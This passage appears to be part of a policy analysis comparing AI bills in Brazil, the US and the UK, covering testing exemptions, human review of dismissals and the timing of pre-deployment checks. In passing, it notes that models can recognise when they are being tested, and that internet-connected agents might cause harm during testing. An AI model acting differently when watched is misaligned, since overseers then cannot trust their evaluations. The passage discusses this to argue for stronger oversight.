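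The delay gives deputies a chance to reconsider two provisions in light of what happened in summer 2026. The exemption for testing made sense when a test could harm only the company that ran it, but it makes less sense for agents that can reach the internet. Deputies could withhold the exemption from tests of such agents. They could also make the preliminary risk assessment compulsory again, at least for general-purpose models.

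Costa's request for human review of dismissals is also unresolved. In June 2026 a congressional committee approved a separate bill that includes a right to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). That bill is about consumers, so dismissed workers would probably still need a clause in Bill 2338 to get a review.

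In the US, the gap about testing matters for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced models. If models can recognise a test, the department would also need to monitor how they behave in ordinary use. The same applies to the safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating in September. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when their sponsors could add such monitoring.

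The other weakness of the American proposals is timing. LaCasse reports that advocates described the White House framework as a process for reviewing models "prior to wider deployment". California's new Senate Bill 813 provides for independent bodies to assess frontier models released on the market. Both checks come too late for a model that does damage while the company is still testing it. Ted Lieu's "kill switch" could help then, if the law covers unreleased models.

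The British government has no AI bill before Parliament, but peers have already proposed most of what such a bill would need. Tarassenko's proposal would give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models. Neville-Jones's would require developers to tell the government what they are working on, and is the only one that could apply to a model before anyone outside the company has used it.
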